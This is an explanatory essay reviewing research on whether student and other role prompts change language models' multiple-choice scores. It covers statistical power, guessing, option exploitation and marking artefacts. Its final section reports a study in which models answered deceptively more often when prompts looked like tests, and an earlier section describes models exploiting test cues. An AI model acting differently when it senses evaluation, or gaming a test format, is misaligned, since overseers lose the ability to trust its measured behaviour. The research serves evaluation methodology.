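| Every Ancient Greek textbook, in the prompt | Allowed |
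| Checking by a contestant who learned Greek from Claude | Allowed |
| How often people succeed at the challenge | "Somewhat cheating" |
| Incorrect answers | "Sort of cheating" |
| The correct answer | "Definitely cheating" |

Filan allowed the textbooks but objected to telling the model that most people fail, even though the textbooks contain far more information about Greek. He wanted contestants to behave as if they had just come across the exercise. Someone in that position could supply textbooks but wouldn't know the success rate, which warns the model that there is a catch.

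Filan also considered a follow-up contest with a second, hidden exercise, in which pasting the accent rules into the prompt would count as cheating. Those accent rules presumably appear in the textbooks he had allowed, but only someone who knew what Claude was getting wrong would pick out that page. His contest rules therefore fit the independence condition better than they fit a simple measure of how much subject matter a prompt contains, and the student sentence is acceptable under the independence condition.

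Filan received just over 20 submissions, and none of those that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Contestants typically asked Claude to check its work, or to produce many answers and choose the best. It seemed to Filan that these attempts did worse on average than giving Claude the exercise alone with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. One AI safety researcher spent about $100 on the problem without getting a correct answer.

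One contestant got the correct answer from Opus 4.6, but only after failing and then learning the solution from Filan. The later prompts stressed how much text the model could use and described the grader as "maximally strict". Filan gave partial credit because the run didn't seem to involve cheating. But a contestant who knows the solution can keep changing the prompt until the model produces it, so this success is weaker evidence that the wording works than a success by someone who couldn't check the answer.

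Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 just over a week after the challenge began. Filan's first attempt with it failed because he hadn't turned on adaptive thinking, which lets the model reason before answering when a task seems hard. With that setting on, Opus 4.7 solved the exercise in one attempt. Filan guessed that the new model was more capable in general and perhaps also divided Greek text into tokens more helpfully. A commenter found that the two models divided the Greek words almost identically, which counts against the second explanation. Filan retired the challenge because contestants could now get the correct answer from a newer model.

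He suspected that Opus 4.6 failed because it was answering as an English speaker learning Ancient Greek, for whom the accent rules are hard, though they were presumably second nature to native speakers. He didn't test this, and said he wasn't sure how anyone would prove or disprove it. If he was right, telling the model it was a student could have made the problem worse.

One contestant had already tried nearly the opposite role, telling Claude that it was an Ancient Greek lecturer preparing solutions for beginners and that its students trusted it. The answer was still wrong and hardly differed from the answer to the plain prompt. This counts slightly against Filan's guess, but it was only one contestant's attempt, and mentioning beginners may have undone some of the role's effect. A better test would run the exercise many times with each role (student, lecturer and native speaker) and with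 no role, and count the accent errors in each case.

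## How much student and other role prompts change scores

The closest published test of the student framing is Alvorada-Bench, Godoy's set of Brazilian entrance-exam questions, because its role-playing prompt casts the model as a student. In August 2025, Godoy tested twenty models with a plain prompt, the student-role prompt and a step-by-step prompt. For most models, the highest and lowest scores across the three prompts were less than one percentage point apart. The widest gap was 1.6 points, for Claude 3 Opus, while OpenAI's o3 varied by only 0.1.

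The student prompt therefore changed each model's score by at most 1.6 points compared with the plain prompt. The gap shows only how far apart the three scores were, not whether the student prompt helped or hurt.

Godoy's prompt also does more than tell the model that it is a student taking a test. It describes, in Portuguese, a high-achieving Brazilian student with broad knowledge of every subject and exceptional exam skills, then recommends eliminating options and watching for typical traps. The effects of the role, the praise and the strategy advice could cancel out, for example if the advice raised the score by a point and the role lowered it by a point.

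Some features of the test may have made the prompts' scores more similar than they would be elsewhere. All three prompts required a fixed format, with the answer letter first and no other text. A model that couldn't reason privately before replying therefore had to choose a letter immediately, even when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Godoy also warns that the exams are public, so models may have trained on them. A model that remembers an answer will probably give it whatever role it is assigned.

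### How many questions a comparison needs

A smaller experiment gave DeepSeek-V3 the role of an experienced network professional taking an exam. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Computer Education?*, compared its scores with and without that role on two professional qualifications:

| Exam | With role | Without role |
|---|---|---|
| China's Network Engineer exam | 100 of 122 (82.0%) | 98 of 122 (80.3%) |
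| Practice questions for Cisco's CCNA | 172 of 199 (86.4%) | 168 of 199 (84.4%) |

With the role prompt, the model answered two more questions correctly on the first exam and four more on the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that role definitions do not substantially influence the model. Translating the questions between Chinese and English had a similar effect, with two more correct answers on the first exam and seven fewer on the second.

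But these exams are too short to support that conclusion. When the same questions go to a model with two prompts, the only informative ones are those it gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other. Let d be the share of such questions, and let δ be the true difference between the two scores. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, an evaluator needs about

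$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

Suppose the prompts disagree on 6 percent of questions and the role truly adds 1.6 points. The model would then get 3.8 percent of questions right only with the role and 2.2 percent right only without it. The formula gives

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.06 - 0.016^2}{0.016^2} \approx 1{,}830$$

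With 122 questions, the chance of detecting such an effect is only about 11 percent, and with 199 it is about 15 percent, so Xiao and colleagues would probably have found nothing significant even if the role helped. Their chi-square test also treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

The same formula gives the smallest difference that a test of a given size can reliably detect. The 6 percent disagreement rate is an assumption. If the prompts disagreed twice as often, detecting a 1.6-point difference would take about 3,670 questions.

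| Questions | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 122 | 6.0 points |
| 199 | 4.8 points |
| 1,830 | 1.6 points |
| 4,515 (Alvorada-Bench) | 1.0 point |
| 14,080 (the MMLU test) | 0.6 points |

Alvorada-Bench therefore provides much better evidence that role prompts have little effect than the DeepSeek experiment does. It is large enough to detect a change of about one point, and most of its models' scores changed by less than that.

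### The early gains from role-play

Older work reports much larger effects. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the version of GPT-3.5 used in ChatGPT in June 2023. They told the model it was an excellent maths teacher, let it reply in character, and put this exchange before every question. Accuracy on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra questions, rose from 53.5 to 63.8 percent.

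Less than half of that gain came from a simple role sentence. The model scored 57.1 percent when told that it was a maths teacher and asked to answer the question, which was nine more correct answers than with no role. The rest of the gain came from praising the teacher, casting the user as a student, and including the model's enthusiastic reply, which the researchers had picked from several samples.

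They also tried roles with no connection to mathematics. These are some of the results on AQuA and on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 simpler word problems, in percent:

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Maths teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Maths rookie | 45.3 | 72.9 |

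Giving the model the role of a police officer raised its AQuA score by more than six points, even though police officers have no special knowledge of algebra, so expertise can't account for most of the improvement. Kong and colleagues suggest that role-play leads the model to reason step by step. Their largest gain, on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, supports this. The model didn't reason in steps by default on that task and scored 23.8 percent. "Let's think step by step" raised the score to 53.2 percent, and the teacher role raised it to 84.2 percent.

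If this explanation is right, role prompts should help much less once models reason without being asked. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, observed that the newest models at the time already seemed to reason this way. They tested several well-known prompting techniques on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, using 750 questions they had checked by hand. Telling the model it was an expert improved accuracy by about 1 percent on average, which was not statistically significant. "Let's think step by step" had an average effect of zero, although its inventors had reported gains of around 36 percent.

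Vaugrante and colleagues also found that an earlier paper on emotional prompts, such as "This is very important to my career", had emphasised the results of its best prompt. When they averaged over all its prompts, the relative improvement on one set of tasks fell from the reported 115 percent to 4.42 percent. Their own experiment can't rule out small gains, since 750 questions are too few to reliably detect a one-point effect in any single model. It does show that the large gains didn't carry over to newer models and cleaner questions.

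### Students and 161 other roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) did test the role of a student in an experiment that began in the same period, reported in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tried 162 roles, including student, professor, janitor, grandmother and chatbot, on 2,410 MMLU questions. They used open models from four families, some of which they added in a later version of the paper. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a student"), and others gave it to the user ("You are talking to a student").

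No role did significantly better than having no role. Most had no significant effect on any given model, and some lowered accuracy. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters were insensitive to all 162 roles. Roles from school and work did only slightly better than those in other categories, and the school category also included professors and tutors, so these results are weak evidence that "student" in particular helps.

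Zheng and colleagues told the models to reply with only an option number, so a role couldn't help by encouraging them to write out their reasoning. This may be why they found nothing like the gains from the maths teacher role. The restriction also makes their experiment a fairly direct test of whether a role helps a model retrieve knowledge, and it apparently didn't help these models.

The researchers found that accuracy would rise significantly if someone chose the best role separately for each question. But identifying that role requires the answer key, and a model that occasionally changes its answer will probably be right in at least one of the 162 roles. When the researchers trained a program to predict the best role for new questions, it did little better than picking one at random. This suggests that many of the changes in answers between roles were close to random.

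### Experts and toddlers

More recent experiments have mostly tested expert roles. In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked six models from OpenAI and Google the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They asked each question 25 times with every prompt. The roles ranged from a "world-class expert" in a named field to a layperson, a young child, and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

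On the science questions, no expert role reliably improved any model's score, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles produced no significant gains for five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained from all five expert roles, including 8.9 points from the engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gains, so Basil and colleagues regard the exception as a quirk of one model.

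Roles that implied ignorance often lowered scores. On the science questions, OpenAI's o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a young child and a toddler, and GPT-4o did worse as a toddler. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points on the same questions when given the role of a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". With so many models and roles, a few significant results will appear by chance, and this gain is probably one of them, since it is hard to see why acting like a young child would help with graduate-level chemistry.

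Asking each question 25 times makes the estimate for that question more precise but doesn't add new questions, so the report could have missed effects of a point or two. The baseline also included a role, because every model received the instruction "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a second role.

Roles can also lower a score by making a model refuse to answer. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in another field, it refused an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. The role presumably did not remove any of the model's scientific knowledge. "You are a student sitting a multiple-choice test" seems less likely to cause such refusals, because students are expected to answer the questions they are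 given.

There is some evidence that expert roles can help slightly. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, told six open models to answer MMLU questions as an expert in the relevant subject. The four Qwen3 models received the following scores, in percent:

| Model | No role | Expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2 | 82.4 |
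| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 | 85.6 |

The largest model's 1.5-point gain is probably real. The full MMLU test is large enough to detect a difference of that size, and the model improved in 34 subjects and got worse in 14. But the expert prompt, unlike the student sentence, also named the subject, which may account for part of the gain.

Zhuang and colleagues found that the language of the role prompt could affect scores much more than the role itself. Llama3-8B scored 61.1 percent with no role, 61.8 percent with an English expert prompt and 33.3 percent with the same prompt in Khmer. Evidently, a prompt that is hard for a model to process can lower its score far more than a flattering role can raise it.

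### When the marking causes the gain

Some recent papers still report very large effects. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combined expert roles with a request to think step by step and reported gains of up to 44 percentage points. It tested 20 models, none newer than GPT-4.1 and its contemporaries.

That gain came from Google's Gemma3-12b on AQuA. The model scored 20.9 percent with a plain prompt, 23.2 percent with "Let's think step by step" and 67.3 percent with an expert role. AQuA questions have five options, so the first two scores are close to random guessing. Yet the same model solved 86 percent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with no role, so it seems very unlikely that its low AQuA scores came from an inability to do algebra.

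The marking may explain the jump. A program searched each reply for the first text that looked like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. A reply that began with the word "A", or went through the options before choosing one, could be marked incorrectly. An expert role could therefore raise the score by changing how the model laid out its reply, without improving the model's algebra. Hua and colleagues traced similar swings to the marking.

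Other results from the experiment fit this explanation. On OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense science questions, the expert role lowered Gemma3-12b's score from 85.4 to 51.4 percent and that of Microsoft's Phi4-14b from 73.2 to 40.0 percent. On GSM8K, whose answers are numbers, not letters, the expert role changed the scores of the five OpenAI models by between −1.4 and +0.3 points.

Khan and colleagues also chose roles for the larger OpenAI models by testing all eight candidates on GPT-4o-mini with the same benchmarks and keeping the best. The best role may have won partly by luck. GPT-4.1 scored 68.5 percent on AQuA with a role it chose itself, compared with 80.3 percent with no role.

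*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested five models on medical questions and found an equally large fall with an expert role. Telling Phi-3 Mini to respond as a practising physician reduced its accuracy on one test, MedQA, from 48.0 to 26.5 percent. The physician role was the worst prompt style overall. This may be partly because a physician talking to a patient might discuss the case at length or recommend further tests instead of picking an option.

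An evaluator who sees a 20-point jump after adding a student role should read some of the replies before deciding that the role brought out hidden knowledge.

### A prompt about being watched

A student taking a test expects someone to mark it, so the framing might work partly by suggesting an audience. Udandarao (2026), in *Let My Crush See Me*, tested a much more colourful version of this idea on Llama-3.1-70B. The prompt told the model "Your crush is secretly watching how you answer" and asked for its best possible effort. These are the results in percent:

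| Test | Plain prompt | Watched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (50 questions) | 54.0 | 68.0 |
| Science questions (20 questions) | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| True-or-false logic | 87.6 | 99.6 |
| Judging causes | 74.3 | 60.4 |
| Working out dates | 84.8 | 87.6 |

The maths gain is seven questions out of 50. If the watched prompt fixed ten wrong answers and made three right answers wrong, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. In science, the model got one answer right out of 20 under one prompt and two under the other. Guessing among four options would get about five right, so the marking program probably failed to recognise the model's answers.

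The plain prompt also didn't ask for the model's best effort, so the experiment can't separate the effects of that request and the audience. The longer watched prompt is evidence against the audience explanation. It added that the crush would be impressed only by the highest effort and precision, and the maths score fell back to 54 percent, the same as with the plain prompt. On the logic questions, "Think step by step" scored 100 percent, slightly better than the short watched prompt.

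Udandarao suggests that the cue may activate careful patterns of response learned from human writing, but doesn't claim that the model feels social pressure. The suggestion might be true, but a test of one model on so few maths and science questions is very weak evidence for it. The loss of nearly 14 points on judging causes also shows that a prompt meant to encourage effort can lower a score.

### Whether "student" invites mistakes

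Under the author model, the word "student" could lower a score by giving more weight to writers who make mistakes. Filan suspected that something similar caused Claude's errors in Greek accents.

The careless student role tested by Kong and colleagues scored 51.6 percent on AQuA, compared with 53.5 percent for no role and 59.8 percent for the police officer. The prompt said that the student never pays attention, makes careless mistakes and has a very poor maths grade. The model agreed that its grade was "probably a disaster", and the researchers put both the prompt and this reply before every question. The low score is therefore not direct evidence of how the student role alone affects performance.

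These roles lowered GPT-3.5's scores surprisingly little. As a careless student, the model still solved 68.7 percent of the simpler word problems. As a maths rookie who didn't understand even the most basic concepts, it solved 72.9 percent, only 2.4 points fewer than with no role. If even roles that explicitly called for poor performance had so little effect, the word "student" by itself would probably have lowered the score very little.

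Researchers who want models to make realistic student mistakes usually have to ask for them. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) cites earlier work by Benedetto and colleagues in which one sentence stating a student's level let GPT-4 imitate weak, average and strong test-takers, although not consistently. A short prompt can therefore reduce a model's accuracy, but this one specified how good the student was, which "You are a student sitting a multiple-choice test" doesn't do.

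The prompts in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) are much more detailed. They list a scale of ability from "Critical" to "Exemplary", explain how often students at different levels should be right, and state which level the model must imitate. They also include the correct answer, to show the model what a weak student is supposed to miss. The researchers also gave their models extra training for the task. These steps suggest that the word "student" alone does not reliably produce human-like errors.

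Newer models seem to be bad at imitating human limitations, even when asked to. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When repeating a list of digits, people managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model perfectly recalled lists of up to 20.

The researchers then told the models to act as human participants in a psychology experiment. On the digit task, this did not change how closely any model matched the human scores. Reminding the models that people have limited memory and make mistakes brought a few of them closer, but the results across all ten tasks were inconsistent. On a task that required tracking who lived where, both prompts made GPT-5.4 less humanlike.

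When the models did make mistakes, they were often unlike human mistakes. With the reminder about memory, 87 percent of the models' incorrect digit lists had the right length, compared with 55 percent of the human ones. The models tended to repeat the whole list with a digit or two changed in the middle, as if they remembered it perfectly and had deliberately added an error. GPT-5.4 became more human-like when the prompt included real people's answers to the same task, but examples from a different memory task barely helped.

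Wang and colleagues tested memory for digits, which is different from knowledge of chemistry, and they didn't test a student role on an exam. Their results still make it less likely that a recent model would make human-like errors merely because a prompt mentions a student.

Alvorada-Bench gives a rough idea of how rarely this could have happened there. Suppose a model answers with its usual accuracy m on most questions but imitates a student with accuracy u on a share s of them. Its score then falls by

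$$s\,(m - u)$$

The o3 model scored about 94.6 percent, and its score varied by 0.1 points between prompts. If the imaginary student would score 50 percent, o3 could have been imitating that student on at most about 0.2 percent of the questions (0.1/44.6). Godoy's prompt described a high achiever, so 90 percent may be a fairer guess, which raises the limit to about 2 percent. Both limits assume that the exam tips in the prompt didn't make up for any losses from imitating the student.

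None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, measures the effect of the sentence "You are a student sitting a multiple-choice test" alone on a model released in 2026. Zheng and colleagues came closest to the bare wording, but their models are now old and their prompts didn't mention a test. Godoy's models are more recent, but the prompt also included praise and exam strategy.

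In the missing experiment, an evaluator would run at least 1,830 questions with and without the sentence about being a student taking a test, and keep everything else the same. The evaluator would also check that the marking program could read both sets of replies. A third prompt, such as "You are a farmer sitting a multiple-choice test", would show whether any change came from the word "student" or from the mention of a test.

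## Whether higher scores show knowledge or skill at taking tests

Even if someone ran that experiment and found that the student sentence added three points, the result wouldn't show why. The model might have used its knowledge of the subject better. It might also have guessed at questions it would otherwise have declined, got more help from the answer options, or written more replies in a form the marking program could read.

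### Guessing instead of declining

A model might have the knowledge to answer 60 of 100 four-option questions. With a bare prompt, it might reply "I don't know" to the other 40 and score 60. If the prompt described it as a student taking a test, it might instead guess at those 40, get ten right on average, and score an average of 70 with the same knowledge.

Educational testing has a standard correction for this:

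$$R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

Here R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers, and k the number of options. Unanswered questions count as neither. The corrected score is 60 − 0 = 60 with the bare prompt and 70 − 30/3 = 60 with the student framing. The correction works because blind guesses among four options produce, on average, three wrong answers for every right one, so a third of the number of wrong answers estimates how many right answers came from guessing.

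The same arithmetic could explain the invented rise from 70 to 73 percent. Suppose that with the bare prompt the model got 70 questions right and 18 wrong, and declined 12. If the framing made it guess at those 12, it would get about three right and nine wrong, bringing the totals to 73 right and 27 wrong. The corrected score is 64 both times. But if the model answered all 100 questions under both prompts, the corrected score rises from 60 to 64, and a greater willingness to guess can't be the reason. Readers therefore need to know how many questions the model left unanswered, as well as the two percentages.

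The original MMLU code compares only the four answer letters, so a model can't leave a question blank. Extra guessing therefore can't explain a higher score under that code.

The correction assumes that every wrong answer was a blind guess, which is often false. If the model could rule out two options on each of the 40 questions, it would get 20 of them right, and its corrected score would be 80 − 20/3, or about 73. The 13 points above 60 could come from partial knowledge of the subject or from clues in the wording of the options, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. The corrected score can also be too low, because a model that knows 60 answers and firmly believes 40 false ones gets about 47, although it never guessed.

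Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary grading rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular evaluations they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Kalai and colleagues think developers who optimise for these scores end up with models that are always in "test-taking" mode.

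If they are right that the model already behaves like someone in an exam, the student sentence may add little. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. One question put to one model is weak evidence, but it shows that a model can guess even when the prompt discourages guessing.

Their proposed remedy is to put the scoring rule in the prompt. The evaluator picks a confidence level t, tells the model to answer only if it is more confident than that, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects to earn

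$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, for example, a mistake costs nine points. Setting t to 1/k makes the penalty 1/(k − 1), the same as in the correction above, so that correction is the special case in which a blind guess breaks even.

When t is zero, mistakes are not penalized, and Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to make its best guess "as if you were taking an exam". This instruction resembles a student framing, which supports the suspicion that the framing could work by encouraging the model to guess. They did not test whether it does.

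They also point out that some real exams penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT. A sensible student leaves some questions blank on those exams. "You are a student sitting a multiple-choice test" doesn't specify the kind of exam, so a model could reasonably take it as a reason to guess or to be careful. An evaluator who wants every question answered would do better to say so in both the bare prompt and the framed one. If the model then answers everything under both prompts, any remaining gain must come from something other than answering more questions.

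### Working from the options

On the question about the whole numbers from 30 to 90, a model might just subtract and get 60. Seeing both 60 and 61 among the options may then lead it to count both ends and change its answer. Without the options, it would have wrongly answered 60. Telling a model that it is taking a multiple-choice test might make it compare its answer with the options more often.

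In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured how much models gain from seeing the answer options. They tested 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K. Many of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered questions in several formats. In one, it saw the question and the options, reasoned, and picked a letter. In another, it saw only the question, reasoned, and wrote its own answer.

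Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options first, and the gap was generally larger for reasoning models. The o3 model was an exception, because it scored 77.3 percent without options and so its gap was at most 22.7 points.

Luck accounts for part of the gap, since a model that can't work out an answer may still pick the right letter. To adjust for this, Raman and colleagues multiplied each score without options by 0.75 and added 25 points, which turns 60 percent into 70. Nearly every model still scored higher with the options than this adjusted score. Another innocent explanation, that models worked out an approximate answer and chose the nearest option, fit only about 23 percent of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

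The researchers also showed the models only the answer options, without the questions. Most models still beat random guessing, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat it by 13 points. In another version, the researchers replaced one option with "No other option is correct," which was the right answer a quarter of the time. Reasoning models that saw only the options chose it 55.8 percent of the time. In their written reasoning, they often treated the item as a trick question, to which "none of the above" is a common answer. Students share this kind of test-taking tip, and the models used it without being told that they were students.

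Some of the 30 to 40 points may come from the marking. A program compared each written answer with the correct one, so it could reject a right answer in an unexpected form. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the program couldn't handle, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. The results show that models can gain a lot from seeing the options, but because the researchers didn't vary the model's role, they don't show whether telling a model it is a student helps it do so.

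The conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* covers the same number of models and benchmarks and adds another problem with the format. The wrong option a model picks often misrepresents the mistake it made. The hasty model above might write 62 when producing its own answer but choose 60 when picking a letter, so its choice would be poor evidence about its arithmetic.

However, a model that uses the answer options to choose may still be drawing on knowledge of the subject. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, both in full and with only the answer options shown. GPT-5 answered 55.7 percent of the ARC science questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers then read 180 examples of written reasoning from three models that had done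 well without the question, to see how they chose their answers.

Sometimes the models relied on superficial cues. One chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options, or inferred the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct a missing ARC question, its version matched the real one 83 percent of the time if it answered correctly and 9 percent if it answered incorrectly. Models also relied on superficial cues more often when they answered incorrectly.

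Ruling out an answer like "spiders eat grass" takes some knowledge of biology, so points earned by eliminating wrong answers do reflect knowledge. The evidence is limited, though, because the benchmarks are public and the researchers couldn't rule out that the models remembered some items. The models' written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced their choices, though it passed three standard consistency checks.

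In one of their examples, a model could pick the correct answer from the options alone. The question was which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer. If telling a model it is a student raised its scores by encouraging it to pick the odd one out, the higher scores would not show that it knew any chemistry.

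### Familiarity with the format

A framing could also raise a score just by making the replies easier to mark, as an expert role may have done for Gemma3-12b on AQuA. In that case the higher score is more accurate, but clearly asking for a single letter would probably raise it as much without a role.

Developers can prepare a model for the format much more thoroughly during training. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" for practices such as adding exam-style questions and answers to the training data. This differs from training on the test questions themselves, which is widely considered improper. The researchers consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but wanted to know how much it distorts comparisons between models.

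They took 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and fitted their scores on MMLU and on GSM8K's school maths problems to the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, and r is the score from random guessing. Scores rise above r once log C passes the threshold c, and α sets how fast they rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models trained with the same amount of computation. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

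The researchers then gave every model the same extra training and tested it again. The training for MMLU used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the training for GSM8K used about 600,000 maths problems. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved far more than the newer ones, and some scored well above chance for the first time.

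To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated the lead by giving extra training to copies of the older models. The copies outscored the originals by roughly as much as the newer models had, and the difference disappeared after both groups received further training.

Newer models may also score higher because they memorised the questions, but an experiment with two other tests counts against this. The usual method for ARC and for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, doesn't use lettered options, and newer models had no apparent advantage with it. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models scored higher again. If they had memorised the questions, they should have scored higher in both formats. They seem instead to have become better at lettered questions.

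Both sides of the dispute over framing can use these results. The older models probably knew much more than their first scores suggested, since practice on other tests is unlikely to have taught them much about MMLU's 57 subjects. This supports the idea that an unfamiliar format can hide knowledge. But it was a mistake to read the newer models' seven-point lead as a sign of greater knowledge, which is the critics' point. One sentence about being a student is a far weaker intervention than 100,000 practice questions. It can also add less to a model that has already had such practice during development, which may be one reason student and other role prompts have had such small effects on recent models.

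### Removing the options

An evaluator can test whether a gain from the student framing depends on the answer options by removing them and running both prompts again. The question about the numbers from 30 to 90 works just as well with a blank for the answer. In their critique of multiple choice, Balepur and colleagues recommend this format, which educators call constructed response, partly because it is closer to what users do. By their estimate, users asked the model to judge or compare answers in only 7.2 percent of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations, and in nearly all the others they asked it to write something.

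The expected result depends on where the gain comes from. If a model knows a share A of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its score with four options is 0.75A + 0.25. Any real gain in A therefore shrinks by a quarter when options are present, because the model would have guessed some of those answers anyway. A three-point gain with options should become a four-point gain without them:

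| | Bare prompt | Student framing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 70% | 73% | 3 |
| Without options, if the framing improves recall | 60% | 64% | 4 |
| Without options, if it only improves use of the options | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The evaluator has to change the prompt's wording, since "multiple-choice test" would be false without the options. "You are a student taking a test" would work in all the framed runs. Some questions make no sense without options, such as those that begin "Which of the following". When Raman and colleagues removed such questions from MMLU-Pro, 7,130 of the 12,032 remained. The evaluator should also use those 7,130 for the scores with options, because they may be easier or harder than the questions removed.

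That is enough questions to detect a gain of about 0.8 points in one format, if the two prompts disagree on 6 percent of questions, as assumed earlier. Comparing the gains in two formats is noisier, so the smallest difference that could be reliably detected would be a little over one point. A gain of three points in one format and zero in the other would therefore show up clearly.

If the gain remains when the answer options are removed, elimination and cues in the options can't explain it. Blind guessing is also an unlikely explanation, since guesses at open questions are rarely right. The replies might still score higher because they are easier to mark, so someone should read a sample from all four runs.

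A gain that disappears is harder to interpret, because models can't retrieve a stored fact equally well in every format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks facts through a language model's training. The model became competent at open questions after 85,000 training steps and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. Once it could retrieve a fact in some other format, it could also retrieve it by the expected point in 72.3 percent of cases on multiple-choice questions, but in only 49.7 percent on open ones. A framing might therefore help a model retrieve something it has learned but can produce only when it sees the answer among the options. This would still be knowledge, but less useful to someone who asks an open question.

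A compromise between the two formats is to ask the question alone, let the model reason, and only then show the options and ask for a letter immediately. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores were a good guide to performance on open questions as long as the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. The answers are also easy to mark. The method doesn't work for most reasoning models, which start reasoning again when the options appear.

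### When the prompt announces a test

The student sentence also tells the model outright that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test "evaluation awareness", and they worry about it mainly when measuring conduct, such as whether a model tells the truth or follows safety rules. On a knowledge test, four lettered options already make it fairly obvious that the model is being tested.

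Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on whether a prompt looks like a test. They started with 371 role-playing scenarios, in most of which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. A simple classifier used the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B to score how closely each prompt resembled ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rewrote each prompt seven times in a more natural style, and the researchers kept the best-scoring version. Six models answered the original and rewritten prompts, and other models labelled each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

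On average, the rewritten prompts raised the rate of honest answers by 12.6 percentage points, lowered the rate of deceptive ones by 25.5 points and raised the rate of refusals by 12.8 points. Claude Opus 4.1's honesty rose most, by 31.5 points, while the smaller of OpenAI's two open models hardly changed. The models were more deceptive when the prompts looked like tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test.

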